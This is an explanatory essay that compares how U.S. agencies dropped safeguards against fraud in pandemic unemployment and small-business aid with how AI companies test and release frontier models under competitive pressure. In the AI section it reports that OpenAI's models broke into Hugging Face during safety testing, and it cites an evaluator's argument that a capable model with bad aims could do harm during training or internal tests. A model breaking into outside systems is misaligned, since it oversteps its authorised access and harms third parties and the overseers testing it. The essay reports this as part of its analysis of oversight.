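# What happens to safeguards when institutions are under extreme pressure to ship quickly: pandemic benefit fraud and AI releases

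## The benefit programmes, their auditors and how an AI model is released

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States paid out about $2 trillion in unemployment benefits and aid to small businesses. Congress wanted the money to reach people within weeks, because those who had lost their income could not wait. To pay it out that quickly, legislators and agencies did without many of their usual safeguards, meaning the checks, rules and independent reviews that stop harm or reveal it. The Government Accountability Office's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud in the unemployment programmes alone was probably between $100 billion and $135 billion, though the Labor Department thinks that estimate is too high.

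Auditors followed these programmes from their first weeks, and their reports bear on the broader question of which safeguards institutions lose when they must ship fast, and whether those safeguards return. Legislators may remove a safeguard, managers may waive it, someone may switch it off by mistake, the volume of work may overwhelm it, or nobody may have built it in the first place. Its return may be only partial. An agency may restore a rule on paper but apply it loosely, or apply it properly again while the earlier damage remains. It may even put everything right and still have nothing to keep the safeguard in place during the next rush.

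Companies that build artificial intelligence face a similar question. They release new models in quick succession, and a rival may get ahead while they test a model for dangers. This is competitive pressure, the fear that someone else will act first. Benefit agencies in 2020 worked under emergency pressure, where delay itself hurt people. The two pressures may weaken safeguards in different ways, so the comparison needs some care.

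### The programmes

The United States has 53 separate unemployment insurance programmes, one for each state plus the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. *Unemployment Insurance* (Isaacs and Whittaker, 2022) explains that state agencies run them and the Employment and Training Administration, a branch of the federal Labor Department, oversees them. People who lose a job through no fault of their own, and who have worked and earned enough beforehand, receive part of their old wage each week, generally for up to 26 weeks. State taxes cover nearly all of the benefits in good times. The agency must confirm every week that each claimant still qualifies, which no other American income-support programme requires. Even before the pandemic, this checking conflicted with the need to pay quickly, because the federal standard is that 87 percent of new claimants get their first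 payment within 14 to 21 days.

The CARES Act, enacted on March 27, 2020, added new programmes to this system. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) covered people whom regular insurance leaves out, such as the self-employed, gig workers and those with too short a work history. According to GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2022), it was the first nationwide unemployment programme to include such workers. States had no process ready for them, and a self-employed applicant has no employer who can confirm a claim. At first, applicants could vouch for their own eligibility without proof, which is called self-certification.

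Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation (FPUC) paid a flat weekly supplement to anyone entitled to even one dollar of unemployment benefit. The supplement was $600 a week through July 2020, and $300 a week from late December 2020 until early September 2021. Nobody had to apply for it separately, so a wrongly approved claim for a small benefit also brought the full supplement. Another programme paid for extra weeks once people had used up their regular benefits.

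The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, ran the two business programmes. Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), private lenders took the applications and made the loans, and the SBA guaranteed them in full, so lenders stood to lose little if a borrower defaulted. Borrowers who spent the money on payroll, rent and other approved costs could have the entire loan forgiven, which made it closer to a grant. Under the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan (EIDL) programme, the SBA lent the money itself and borrowers had to repay it, although the programme also gave some smaller grants.

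The figure below for regular benefits comes from *Unemployment Insurance* (Dodaro, 2023), testimony to Congress by the head of GAO. The two pandemic unemployment figures come from the Department of Labor's *Families First Coronavirus Response Act and Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security*, a table of federal funding to the states. The loan figures come from GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025).

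| Programme | Who handled applications | Who could get it | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unemployment insurance | State agencies | Laid-off employees with enough work history | $209 billion, including extended benefits, April 2020 to September 2022 |
| PUA | State agencies | Self-employed, gig and other workers outside regular insurance | $132 billion |
| FPUC | State agencies, automatically | Anyone drawing unemployment benefits | $444 billion |
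| PPP | Private lenders, with an SBA guarantee | Small businesses and nonprofits | $800 billion |
| EIDL | The SBA itself | Small businesses and nonprofits | $385 billion |

For comparison, regular unemployment benefits cost $27.6 billion in the whole of fiscal year 2018, by Isaacs and Whittaker's figures.

### The scale of the rush

In the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022), Labor Department officials described a tenfold rise in claims, which the unemployment system had never faced in its 85 years. The audit's counts roughly support this. States received 11 million initial claims for regular benefits in 2019, and more than 101 million for regular benefits and PUA combined between late March 2020 and mid-March 2021.

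Those are counts of claims, and not every claim comes from a jobless worker. State officials told GAO that spikes in Louisiana in November 2020 and New York in January 2021 were influxes of potentially fraudulent claims. But the first wave plainly reflected a collapse in employment. In April 2020 the employed share of the adult population fell to 51.3 percent, the lowest in a series that goes back to 1948.

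Demand on a single state agency could rise far more than tenfold. *Key Insights* (2021), the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's digest of audit work from around the country, reports that Washington State received over 180,000 claims in one week of March 2020. Its weekly count had passed 10,000 only four times in all of 2019. The digest also reports that the unemployment call centre in Kansas, a state of about three million people, received roughly 12.5 million calls in April 2020.

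Meanwhile, the same agencies had to start programmes that had not existed in February. The Labor Department said states were paying new benefits within one to two months, whereas even a swift launch of a government benefit programme would normally take 30 to 48 months. Officials offered that comparison to defend their record, and it reads more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. But the inspector general's auditors found that states got PUA running in 38 days on average, which would be less than a tenth of the normal time even if that were half as long as officials said.

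The SBA's inspector general told a House committee that the agency had carried out more than 14 years' worth of lending within 14 days (Ware, 2021), a figure that is often repeated. The Cato Institute (2021), a think tank, puts the SBA's main loan programme at an average of 62,000 loans and $16.7 billion a year from 2000 to 2019. At that rate, 14 years of lending comes to about $234 billion. Congress first allotted $349 billion for the PPP, so the claim is at least roughly the right size. The number of loans grew much more than the dollar amount. By early April 2021 the SBA had backed about 9.1 million PPP loans, nearly 150 ordinary years' worth.

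### Who audits, and what a finding means

Much of what is known about the lost safeguards comes from three kinds of auditor. GAO is an independent, non-partisan agency that works for Congress and examines how the government spends money. It can compare departments. An inspector general works inside a single department but independently of its managers. Congress created these offices in 1978 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Each has auditors, who test whether a programme works as it should, and criminal investigators, who build cases against individuals. Inspectors general can also demand records, and the Labor Department's inspector general subpoenaed every state unemployment agency for claims data. State auditors do similar work on their own state's agencies, and they often see details of forms and software that federal auditors miss.

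These bodies recommend changes, but agencies can refuse them. When Ware's office reported on the early disaster loans, SBA management disagreed with the findings and only partly accepted nine of the ten recommendations, although it then acted on most of them.

An audit finding is different from a conviction. For the Labor Department audit, auditors drew a random sample of 214 claimants from California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. Data scientists looked for warning signs in each case, such as an address or bank account that many claimants shared, and auditors then checked the case files and claims data for supporting evidence. One claimant had filed from a three-bedroom house that was also the address on 90 other claims. The auditors concluded that states had paid 118 of the 214 improperly, and they called 25 claimants "likely" fraudsters because no court had convicted anyone.

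Auditors count a payment as improper if it went to the wrong person, was for the wrong amount, or lacks the documents to show that it was right. It need not involve dishonesty, so the rate of improper payments doesn't measure theft. Michigan's PUA form at first omitted a required question about whether applicants were able and available to work. The auditors rated 67.9 percent of the benefit money they tested there as improper, largely because of that omission, but only 3.9 percent as likely fraud.

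Fraud can be potential, likely or confirmed. Potential fraud is a case with warning signs. GAO found such signs for 3.7 million of 13.4 million recipients of SBA pandemic money, but cautioned that they are not proof. Likely fraud is a case that a reviewer has examined and judged fraudulent. Confirmed fraud has been established by a court, and there is far less of it. By January 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general had opened over 198,000 complaints and investigations about unemployment benefits. Dodaro counted at least 380 guilty pleas and three convictions at trial on federal charges. Prosecutions take years and many thieves are never identified, so convictions show only the minimum amount of fraud. The total can only be estimated from samples, and those estimates are open to dispute.

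### From a trained model to a released one

Releasing an AI model also involves a series of checks. These apply mainly to frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Once a company has trained one, its own staff test whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. They also test how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users or goes along with harmful requests. They add protections, such as filters and training the model to refuse, and try to get around them.

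Outside testers, including specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, may then get access to the unreleased model. The company writes up the results in a system card, a public document on the model's tests and safeguards. Its managers decide whether to release the model under the company's safety framework, which is its published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. After release, the company monitors use for abuse and can close accounts or tighten the filters. In practice the steps overlap, and a company may still be testing the model while drafting the system card.

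Outside testers have nothing like an inspector general's subpoena, so they depend on the company's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily and that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them. Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use, and some now get days to test when they used to get weeks.

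System cards and safety frameworks also began as voluntary practices, but the law now requires some of this work. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. Normally, the company still sets its own thresholds and decides whether to release a model.

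### Checks beforehand and checks afterwards

In both fields, the timing of a check matters a great deal. What auditors call a preventive control is a check that a claim or a model must pass before the money is paid or the public gets access. Examples include comparing a new claim with claims in other states before the first payment, and testing an unreleased model for hacking ability. A detective control finds harm after it has happened. The unemployment system has a standing one called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, in which investigators take a sample of decided claims and reconstruct each from the start to see whether the state got it right. Similarly, AI companies monitor released models for misuse.

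The same check can run before or after payment. Washington State had a procedure for spotting claims at high risk of identity theft, but until May 14, 2020 the agency ran it only after paying the claims. It worked on the same data but ran too late to stop a first payment. An agency in that position has to pay and chase, sending the money first and trying to recover it later. GAO's guidance to agencies emphasises prevention as more cost-effective. Checks after payment are still needed, because without something like the accuracy survey nobody learns how often the earlier checks fail.

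The line between checking before harm and checking after it is less clear for AI, because an unreleased model may already be doing damage, whereas an unpaid claim has cost the public only the paperwork. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims would cause harm during training or internal tests. Axios reports that some evaluators now want outside testing to start during training. If they are right, a test scheduled for the last weeks before release can still protect the public, but it may come too late to protect the company's own systems or any others the model can reach.

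## How the checks on pandemic benefits were lost

Most of the checks that benefit agencies lost in 2020 should have happened before a claim was paid. Auditors found examples of all five kinds of loss, from checks that Congress barred by law to checks that nobody had ever built. Who could have prevented a loss depends on its cause. For example, a manager can reverse a waiver in a day, but an agency has to wait for Congress to lift a statutory bar.

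### Removed by law

In its ordinary disaster lending, the SBA makes applicants authorise the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to release their tax information, which staff use to confirm who the applicant is, whether they can repay and how much income they have lost. For EIDL, the pandemic version of these loans, the CARES Act prohibited the SBA from requiring tax returns and let it approve a loan on a credit score alone. GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2026) reports that SBA officials describe tax records as their primary tool for verifying identity and preventing fraud in their other programmes. The Act also made the agency accept an applicant's statement, under penalty of perjury, that the business was eligible, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

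The SBA interpreted the ban on requiring tax information as covering only first applications, so it still demanded that information from anyone who challenged a refusal or asked for a larger loan. Applicants who challenged a refusal therefore faced a tougher check than those approved the first time. Congress lifted the ban in late December 2020, but the SBA Office of Inspector General found that the agency kept lending without the tax check for about four more months.

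### The dispute over self-certification

PUA also relied on applicants' own statements, and officials disagreed about how much checking Congress had ruled out. Under the CARES Act, the Secretary of Labor "shall" pay PUA to anyone who does not qualify for other unemployment benefits and who certifies that they could work but are unemployed for one of the listed COVID-related reasons. Applicants generally ticked a box beside a reason and acknowledged a warning about fraud.

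The Act also adopted the regulations of an older programme, Disaster Unemployment Assistance, except where they conflicted with its own terms. Those regulations let a state start paying on the applicant's word, but within 21 days the applicant must provide evidence of past or planned work, such as pay stubs, tax returns or a business licence, or lose the benefit.

In April 2020 the Labor Department told states that this 21-day rule did not apply to PUA. The department's inspector general disagreed. On May 26, Lewis (2020), in *The Pandemic Unemployment Assistance Program Needs Proactive Measures*, argued that the two sets of rules were compatible. A state could pay at once, as Congress wanted, and ask for documents three weeks later to justify further payments. The Act did not specify what should happen to someone who never sent any, so the 21-day rule could fill the gap. Without it, a person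 could keep collecting an average of $775 a week (a $175 minimum benefit plus the $600 supplement) on an undocumented statement. Lewis urged the department to ask Congress what it had meant. The department could instead use a clause that let the Secretary set "additional criteria".

The department's chief lawyer and the head of its employment agency replied on June 5 in *Response to the Office of Inspector General's (OIG) Alert Memorandum* (O'Scannlain and Pallasch, 2020). They argued that Congress had listed two conditions and made payment mandatory for anyone who met them, and that requiring proof of employment would add a third. They cited a dictionary that defines self-certification as a declaration made without independent evidence. They also noted that the older disaster law let officials decide how applicants should show that a disaster had cost them their work, whereas here Congress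 had chosen the method itself. They read the "additional criteria" clause as permission to add more reasons of the same kind, because it came at the end of the list of COVID-related reasons.

They were probably right about that clause, but their claim that the 21-day rule conflicted with the Act is less certain. Under the disaster rules, a claim begins with an unproven statement, so accepting one at the start does not obviously forbid asking for proof later. But the 21-day rule cuts off people who meet both of the Act's conditions, which is hard to reconcile with "shall". Both sides accepted that fraud was a risk. The department promised to consult Congress, which added a documentation requirement at the end of the year.

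Even on the department's reading, the law had not removed every check on PUA. O'Scannlain and Pallasch agreed that states must obtain proof of wages before paying more than the minimum benefit. If the proof never came, the state had to cut later payments to the minimum and treat the excess as an overpayment. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined 98 PUA claimants in four states and found that 31 had received more than the minimum without the documents. Congress was not to blame for those payments, because the law still required proof. The rule did not, however, protect the $600 supplement.

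### Waived by managers

Despite the bar on tax records, the SBA could still use Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that lets agencies compare applicants with lists of, for example, dead people and firms banned from federal contracts. In 2020 the SBA made PPP and EIDL loans without first running this check. In *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), the SBA lists Do Not Pay among the checks it later added to both programmes and concedes that "missteps" in the early months had weakened its defences.

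SBA staff also approved disaster loans in batches instead of one at a time. By July 31, 2020, the agency had received over 14 million EIDL applications and approved 3.2 million of them, so reading every file carefully would have required far more staff. The SBA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had "lowered the guardrails" to speed up the process.

The SBA's leaders have given conflicting accounts of who was responsible. In July 2020 its head, Jovita Carranza, blamed "lowered guardrails required by Congress". By 2023, under a new administration, an SBA official named DeVries had blamed the previous one, telling the inspector general in a letter quoted by Good Morning America that it had "unnecessarily deflated the control environment". Carranza was right about tax records and self-certification, but Congress had not told the SBA to ignore Do Not Pay. An SBA insider told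 POGO, a watchdog group, that the agency could have prevented much of the fraud, in part by training staff better, verifying tax information systematically and asking all loan applicants for photo identification. The law prevented the tax check for first applications, but the SBA did not need permission from Congress to train its staff better.

State managers made similar choices. In the Labor Department inspector general's survey, 54 percent of the states that replied had temporarily suspended work on payment accuracy and fraud so they could pay claimants faster, and 77 percent had moved staff to claims processing from the units that prevent, investigate and recover wrongful payments. California went further in March 2020 and indefinitely postponed most of the eligibility decisions it was supposed to make, according to the California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021).

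The federal government told states to hurry. On April 10, 2020, the White House budget office told agencies to put rapid payment first, while reminding them to balance speed against steps to limit fraud. The inspector general's auditors accepted that speed was required but said that suspending eligibility procedures was not. They read the memo correctly, but this gave little help to a manager who needed the same trained staff to pay claims quickly and check eligibility.

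### Switched off by mistake: California's stop-payment alerts

The Employment Development Department (EDD), California's unemployment agency, normally checks details on a claim, such as the Social Security and driver's licence numbers, against government records. If something does not match, the system puts a stop-payment alert on the claim and staff ask the claimant for proof of identity. Eligible claimants who provide it then receive the withheld payments.

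When claims surged, EDD's leaders looked for barriers to payment that they could remove, and in April 2020 they began waiving these alerts. They knew the claims had unresolved identity problems but believed other safeguards in the computer system would keep blocking payment until staff had dealt with them.

On most of the claims, the other safeguards stopped payments for future weeks but not for weeks already past. This gap was especially costly in 2020 because EDD was backdating new claims automatically. The Labor Department had told states to start pandemic claims from the week the person first became unemployed, which could be as early as February, so EDD had its staff enter whatever date the claimant gave. A claim could arrive with months of benefits already owed, and once EDD waived the alert, the system could pay for all those weeks. By the time the other safeguards blocked further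 payments, much of the money had already gone.

The auditor traced one such claim, filed on August 3, 2020, by someone who said they had lost their work 26 weeks earlier, on February 2. EDD stopped payment the same day, but then waived the alert and paid almost $22,000 for the backdated weeks. The $600 supplement was available for about 17 of those weeks, so it probably made up around $10,000 of the total. Other safeguards stopped any further payments, but EDD never managed to confirm the claimant's identity.

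EDD kept waiving the alerts into August. By then it had paid more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it later judged potentially fraudulent. It had also paid $490 million on another 93,000 claims before confirming that the claimants were genuine, so the waiver spared many real claimants a wait. The suspicious claims averaged about $13,000 each, compared with roughly $5,300 for the genuine ones. The difference may be because impostors claimed as many past weeks as they could, but the auditor did not test this.

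The auditor blamed poor planning. EDD had never worked out which safeguards it could relax in a recession or what each one protected, so its leaders had to guess during the rush.

### Overwhelmed by volume

California also had a check that could have exposed impostors using the names of people who were still working. EDD compares its benefit records with wage data from California employers every day and with national data every week. A match means that someone appears to be drawing wages and benefits at the same time. EDD then mails the employer a form, and it keeps paying benefits until the employer returns the form and a staff member reads it and decides what to do.

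The automatic part of this check kept working, and between March and November 2020 it produced more than 840,000 matches, four times as many as in 2019. Staff could not keep up with the paper part. By the end of November they had completed only 113,000 reviews, about 13 percent of the matches, and were still working through forms that had arrived in August.

EDD's other fraud work depended on just as few people. Two employees handled daily lists of suspicious claims and had to stop each payment by hand. On the six days the auditor checked between April and June, every list had more than 1,000 claims. EDD automated the payment stops in late July. It had only one position for reading fraud reports from the public, and that position became vacant the same month. Reports peaked at more than 1,800 in one day in September, compared with 6,000 in all of 2019. From April through October, EDD responded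 to less than 2 percent of the reports that came through its website.

Private lenders could be overwhelmed too. One PPP lender went from 200 loans a year to almost 500,000, or well over 1,000 a day. It could hardly have reviewed each borrower as carefully as before.

### Never built

People in prison are not available for work, so they normally cannot draw unemployment benefits. A state can find claims made in their names by comparing its claims with prison records. By 2016, 35 states were doing this with state prison data and 28 with county jail data, but California was not doing it. EDD told the legislature in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that it was considering such a match, but the head of its investigation division, who had held the job since April 2016, knew of no discussions with the prison authorities about it until 2020. After EDD learned that criminals were exploiting the gap, it spent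 months negotiating for the data. It later estimated that it had paid about 45,000 claimants whose details matched those of prisoners.

Washington State's experience may help to explain the delay. The state ran its jail match three times a week, and in about 16 months it denied benefits in nearly 1,500 cases and recovered almost $250,000. Those results were useful but modest, so a department with many other computer projects could easily put off a match of its own. Not having one became far more expensive under PUA, because there was no employer to contradict a claim.

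Most states also could not see each other's claims. The national association of state workforce agencies ran a shared database, the Integrity Data Hub, that could identify people who had claimed in several states, but in March 2020, 50 of the 53 state agencies were not using its multi-state comparison.

### The loss of measurement and oversight

The rush also weakened the checks that come after payment. The Labor Department let states suspend the Benefit Accuracy Measurement survey from April 1 to June 30, 2020, because their workload had suddenly increased. These were some of the most expensive months of the crisis. States drew about $281 billion for the three main pandemic unemployment programmes from April through July, more than in the next eight months combined.

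The department still published an improper payment rate for 2020 of 9.7 percent, near the bottom of the range for the previous 18 years. But the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General pointed out that this rate was based on claims from July 2019 through March 2020 and represented only 8 percent of the programme year's spending. Continuing the survey would have solved only part of the problem, because it did not cover PUA.

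The inspector general might have filled some of the gap but could not get the data. Labor Department guidance from December 2016 required states to share claims data with the inspector general only for fraud investigations, not audits, and only under a signed agreement. *The Employment and Training Administration Needs to Issue Guidance* (Hantz, 2021), a report from the inspector general's office, argued that this contradicted the law that created inspectors general, which gives them access to records for both audits and investigations. The department replied that its regulations required states to disclose what was necessary to run the programme properly. It thought fraud investigations met that test and audits did not, so it believed it had no power to make states hand over data for audits.

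Early in the pandemic the inspector general asked the department to change its guidance, and the department declined. On June 5, 2020 O'Scannlain and Pallasch wrote that the department was working with the inspector general's investigators to ensure access to state data. Two weeks later the inspector general sent 54 subpoenas. Getting complete and usable data from all the states took about four months, and a second round in December took more than three. The largest group of suspicious payments involved Social Security numbers used in several states, which no state could detect from its own records. In August 2021 the department required states to share the data for audits. By then the states had drawn down about 93 percent of the money.

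This restriction was more than three years old when the pandemic began, so emergency pressure did not create it. But during the pandemic, delaying an audit by a few months put far more money at risk than it would have in a normal year.

### The early warnings

Before the SBA approved the first PPP loan, its inspector general's office warned it that the program needed strong checks from the start. The office based this warning on audits of earlier stimulus and disaster lending. The CARES Act was already law by then, so the warning came too late to change what Congress had written, but it could still have influenced the choices left to the SBA, such as whether to use Do Not Pay.

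In unemployment insurance, the Labor Department reminded states in April 2020, and again in May, that they still had to guard against fraud. An audit by the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the department's guidance did not sufficiently address the risk of fraud. When the office surveyed states for a report in October 2020, 53 percent of those that replied said Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) was vulnerable to fraud, and they named self-certification as one of the main reasons.

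California received a more specific warning in May 2020, when the inspector general told EDD to expect at least $1.2 billion in potential fraud from the 2.9 million claims it had received in March and April. EDD made no substantial change to its fraud detection until late July. In mid-July Bank of America, which issued the debit cards that carried the benefits, sent EDD a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts. In early September it sent another list of more than 150,000. EDD could not show the auditor that it had responded to either list.

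The bank's lists were more useful than general reminders to prevent fraud, because they identified particular accounts that EDD could have examined. The reminders included no guidance on how a state could prevent fraud while also paying millions of new claimants, and they brought no extra investigators.

### What the lost checks had in common

Nearly all of these checks compared what an applicant said with evidence from another source, such as a tax return, an employer or a prison register. Many required a person to act before money could go out or before the next payment could be stopped. In the unemployment agencies, the people who knew how to do that work also knew how to process claims, so working on a suspicious claim took time away from paying other people.

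EDD's employer match fits this explanation well, because the computer kept finding suspicious claims long after the staff had fallen behind. A check that survived at the SBA also supports it. The agency's new EIDL system automatically screened applicants for low credit scores, open bankruptcies and unpaid child support. It checked applicants against outside evidence and could block a loan before payment, yet the SBA kept it running through millions of applications. The screening needed hardly any staff time. It was also much weaker than checking tax records, because a good credit score does not show that a business exists or what it earns.

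The pressure of the pandemic exposed California's lack of a system for matching benefit claims against prison records, but did not cause it. The state lacked this check because of decisions made years earlier, and the check would have taken little work to run once built.

Missing outside evidence may not fully explain why fraud rates differed between states. If it did, Michigan should have had the least fraud of the four states that the Labor Department's inspector general tested in depth, because only Michigan took part in both the multi-state comparison and a new identity verification service. Its likely-fraud rate of 3.9 percent was well below California's 19.2 percent and Georgia's 7.8 percent, but above the 2.2 percent in Kentucky, which used neither service. With only about 50 sampled claimants per state, the difference between Michigan and Kentucky may be chance. Timing may also have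 mattered. In June 2020 the Labor Department expected the identity service to be ready in July, about halfway through the period that the auditors tested, so Michigan probably went through the first surge of claims without it.

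## How much was stolen, and how much the missing checks explain

Official figures for pandemic fraud range from $5.3 billion to more than $200 billion. They cover different programmes, and their standards of proof differ: some include every suspicious payment, others only those an agency has investigated. None shows how much the missing checks would have saved, because unemployment insurance lost money to fraud even when its checks were working.

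### Fraud in unemployment benefits

GAO estimates that fraud in the regular and temporary unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion across all 53 jurisdictions from April 2020 to May 2023. That is 11 to 15 percent of all benefits, which totalled about $900 billion according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

GAO reviewed a sample of payments and checked the recipients against other federal databases. It flagged payments to people listed as dead and payments with several signs of fraud, The Washington Times (2023) reports. One email address in the sample was linked to over 2,000 other payments. GAO then projected its findings to the whole system using a statistical model of claims and economic conditions. It also used imputation, which fills gaps in data with estimated values. No court had ruled on most of these cases, so the range is an estimate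 of likely fraud.

Earlier estimates were lower. In December 2022 GAO put the fraud at over $60 billion. It applied the low end of the Labor Department's 2021 fraud rate for regular unemployment insurance to all unemployment spending, an extrapolation that Dodaro told Congress to interpret with caution. In February 2023 the Labor Department's inspector general estimated over $76 billion. An opinion piece, RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023), gives the inclusion of PUA fraud in GAO's new estimate as a key reason for the later jump.

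The Labor Department objected to the new figure before GAO published it. In a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the department criticised GAO's sampling and wrote that its model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". GAO replied that it had used a 95 percent confidence interval to account for the size and design of the sample, and several data sources and validity checks to account for uncertainty in identifying fraud.

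The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If reviewers mistook honest claimants for fraudsters, a larger sample would repeat the mistake, so GAO's defence of its estimate depends mainly on its validity checks. Reviewers could also miss fraud, because an impostor who used one stolen identity and a new email address might leave no warning signs. The department had no fraud estimate of its own for PUA, and it did not deny that fraud was rampant early in the pandemic. GAO's range is still the most complete national estimate, though it is well below some private guesses, which put fraud at nearly half of all benefits.

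States have formally identified far less. By May 2023 they had reported $55.8 billion in overpayments, including $5.3 billion they classed as fraud. Before recording an overpayment, a state must investigate, notify the claimant and hear their side, which takes time even when the claimant is a real person.

State records are also uneven. According to AEI's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Data Continue to Amaze*, another opinion piece, California officials reported $11 billion in "confirmed" fraud in 2021 and tied 95 percent of the fraudulent payments to PUA. "Confirmed" meant found by the state's own agency, since courts had not ruled on anything like that sum. Yet a Labor Department letter listed only $43 million in PUA overpayments for the state. State auditors have published estimates too, but the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* cautions that their scope and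 methods vary too much for the figures to be added together.

By the time of GAO's $60 billion estimate, the Labor Department's inspector general had flagged only about $45 billion in potential fraud, according to CBS News' *Pandemic jobless benefits fraud likely tops $60 billion*. Potential fraud would normally be the largest category, but the office had searched for just a few high-risk patterns, such as Social Security numbers used in several states or belonging to dead people. Such a count includes some innocent people and misses thieves who don't fit the patterns.

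### The improper payment rate for PUA

In August 2023 the Labor Department reported that 35.9 percent of PUA spending was improper. In RealClearPolicy's breakdown, overpayments made up 17.0 percent, or about $22 billion of the programme's $132 billion, and underpayments made up another 1.5 percent, or about $2 billion. The department could not determine whether payments making up the remaining 17.4 percent, about $23 billion, were valid.

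Nearly half of the improper payment rate therefore reflects missing evidence, as might be expected in a programme that took applicants at their word for nine months. A self-employed hairdresser who told the truth but never had to send in a tax return could end up in the same group as an impostor. Overpayments also include honest mistakes. The department said its analysis "does not isolate fraud" and declined to estimate how much of the money thieves had taken. The rate could also miss some fraud, since an impostor with good forged documents would look like a properly paid claimant.

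RealClearPolicy attempts the estimate of PUA fraud that the department declined to make. It assumes that 45 percent of the weekly federal supplement went to PUA claimants, which brings their total benefits to about $330 billion. It also assumes that fraud in the other programmes ran at 8.57 percent, the rate used to reach the inspector general's $76 billion figure, and assigns the rest of GAO's estimate to PUA. This puts PUA fraud at $51 billion to $86 billion, or 15 to 26 percent of PUA benefits.

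Both assumptions are guesses. But the result is in line with an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, which found that about one dollar in five initially paid through PUA in four states went to likely fraudsters. The auditors had chosen those states partly for their risk of fraud, so they were not typical. A later audit of ten other states found signs of potential fraud in 10.8 percent of PUA claims, though the Inspector General's office says its indicators do not capture all the fraud in the programme.

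### The dispute over business loans

The SBA and its inspector general's office (SBA OIG) published fraud figures for the agency's two big loan programmes in the same month, and the inspector general's was more than five times the agency's. SBA OIG (2023) counted 4.5 million of the 22.1 million loans and grants as potentially fraudulent. These were worth over $200 billion, or 17 percent of the $1.2 trillion the agency had paid out. The SBA estimated that $36 billion, or 3 percent, was likely fraud.

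The inspector general's office searched the loan records for 11 indicators of fraud. These included warnings from the SBA's screening system, shared bank accounts, suspicious email addresses, and PPP borrowers who had defaulted or never obtained forgiveness. The office also used link analysis, which connects loans through shared details and can reveal groups of false applications that look normal individually. It believed that every loan it identified warranted investigation.

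The SBA's computers initially flagged even more, over $400 billion. The SBA compares this initial screening to an airport metal detector, which often goes off for harmless objects. Staff then did more than 3.4 million reviews of flagged or randomly chosen files, cleared most of the flags, and referred the remaining suspicious cases to the inspector general. The $36 billion combines those referrals with a projection for files still under review.

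In *Response to COVID-19 Pandemic EIDL and PPP Loan Fraud Landscape* (DeVries, 2023), the SBA gave examples of these false alarms. One system warning flagged companies whose names did not match their documents, but manual reviews suggested that over 75 percent of these cases had an innocent explanation, often a typing error. Thousands of businesses had two loans under the same tax number because the SBA opened a second loan when it granted them an increase. The agency thought the inspector general's method would probably count over $6 billion of those loans as suspicious. Some PPP borrowers had not applied for forgiveness because they found the forms intimidating or wrongly thought small loans did not require an application.

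DeVries also argued from repayments. The inspector general's estimate implied that 34 percent of EIDL money was potentially fraudulent, but thieves rarely repay what they steal. By June 2023, borrowers who had repaid or begun to repay held 74 percent of the loan dollars. Another 12 percent was overdue with no payments made, and 14 percent was not yet due. Even if every borrower in the last two groups were a thief, that would be only 26 percent of the money. The full 34 percent could therefore be actual fraud only if many thieves had started repaying.

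The SBA also used repayments to check its own figure. It projected that borrowers with 85.6 percent of EIDL lending would eventually make at least one payment, and that borrowers with another 8.1 percent would make none because of ordinary economic problems. That left 6.3 percent, or about $24 billion, as possible fraud. Staff had referred or expected to refer a similar amount of EIDL money, $28 billion.

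The agreement offers limited reassurance because the 8.1 percent is an assumption that the SBA drew from past disasters, and a modest change to it would move the result by billions of dollars. A first payment also does not prove that an application was honest. The owner of a real restaurant could claim twice its actual revenue, receive a larger loan than the rules allowed and still repay it. The test cannot work for forgiven PPP loans or EIDL grants, because recipients did not have to repay either.

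The inspector general's office expected to find more fraudulent loans as it obtained new data and uncovered more schemes. In March 2025 it repeated the $200 billion figure (Coleman, 2025, *SBA OIG Urges SBA to Investigate $200 Billion of COVID-19 Fraud*). Because the office also blamed weak controls at the SBA, the agency had a reason to prefer a low estimate. GAO noted that the SBA could not run some of the comparisons that GAO did, because the agency had no access to the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of employment records.

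The SBA's evidence makes it hard to use the $200 billion as an estimate of theft. Gene Sperling, the White House official overseeing pandemic spending, also said in KSL's *Watchdog estimates $200 billion in COVID-19 relief fraud* that people should remember it as potential fraud. But the $36 billion is probably too low, because a reviewer can explain a warning by tracing a mismatch to a typing error without checking whether the business told the truth about its income.

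### What the four-state audit shows about causes

Auditors usually identify causes by judgement, connecting a missing check to a wrongful payment in the same programme. The Labor Department's inspector general blamed the improper payments of 2020 on states skipping required eligibility procedures, federal oversight coming too late, PUA relying on self-certification, and the department suspending its accuracy survey. The survey checks claims only afterwards, so suspending it hid the damage but could hardly have let a particular false claim through. The later ten-state audit listed self-certification, the tenfold rise in claims and the difficulty of starting new programmes as causes, without separating their effects.

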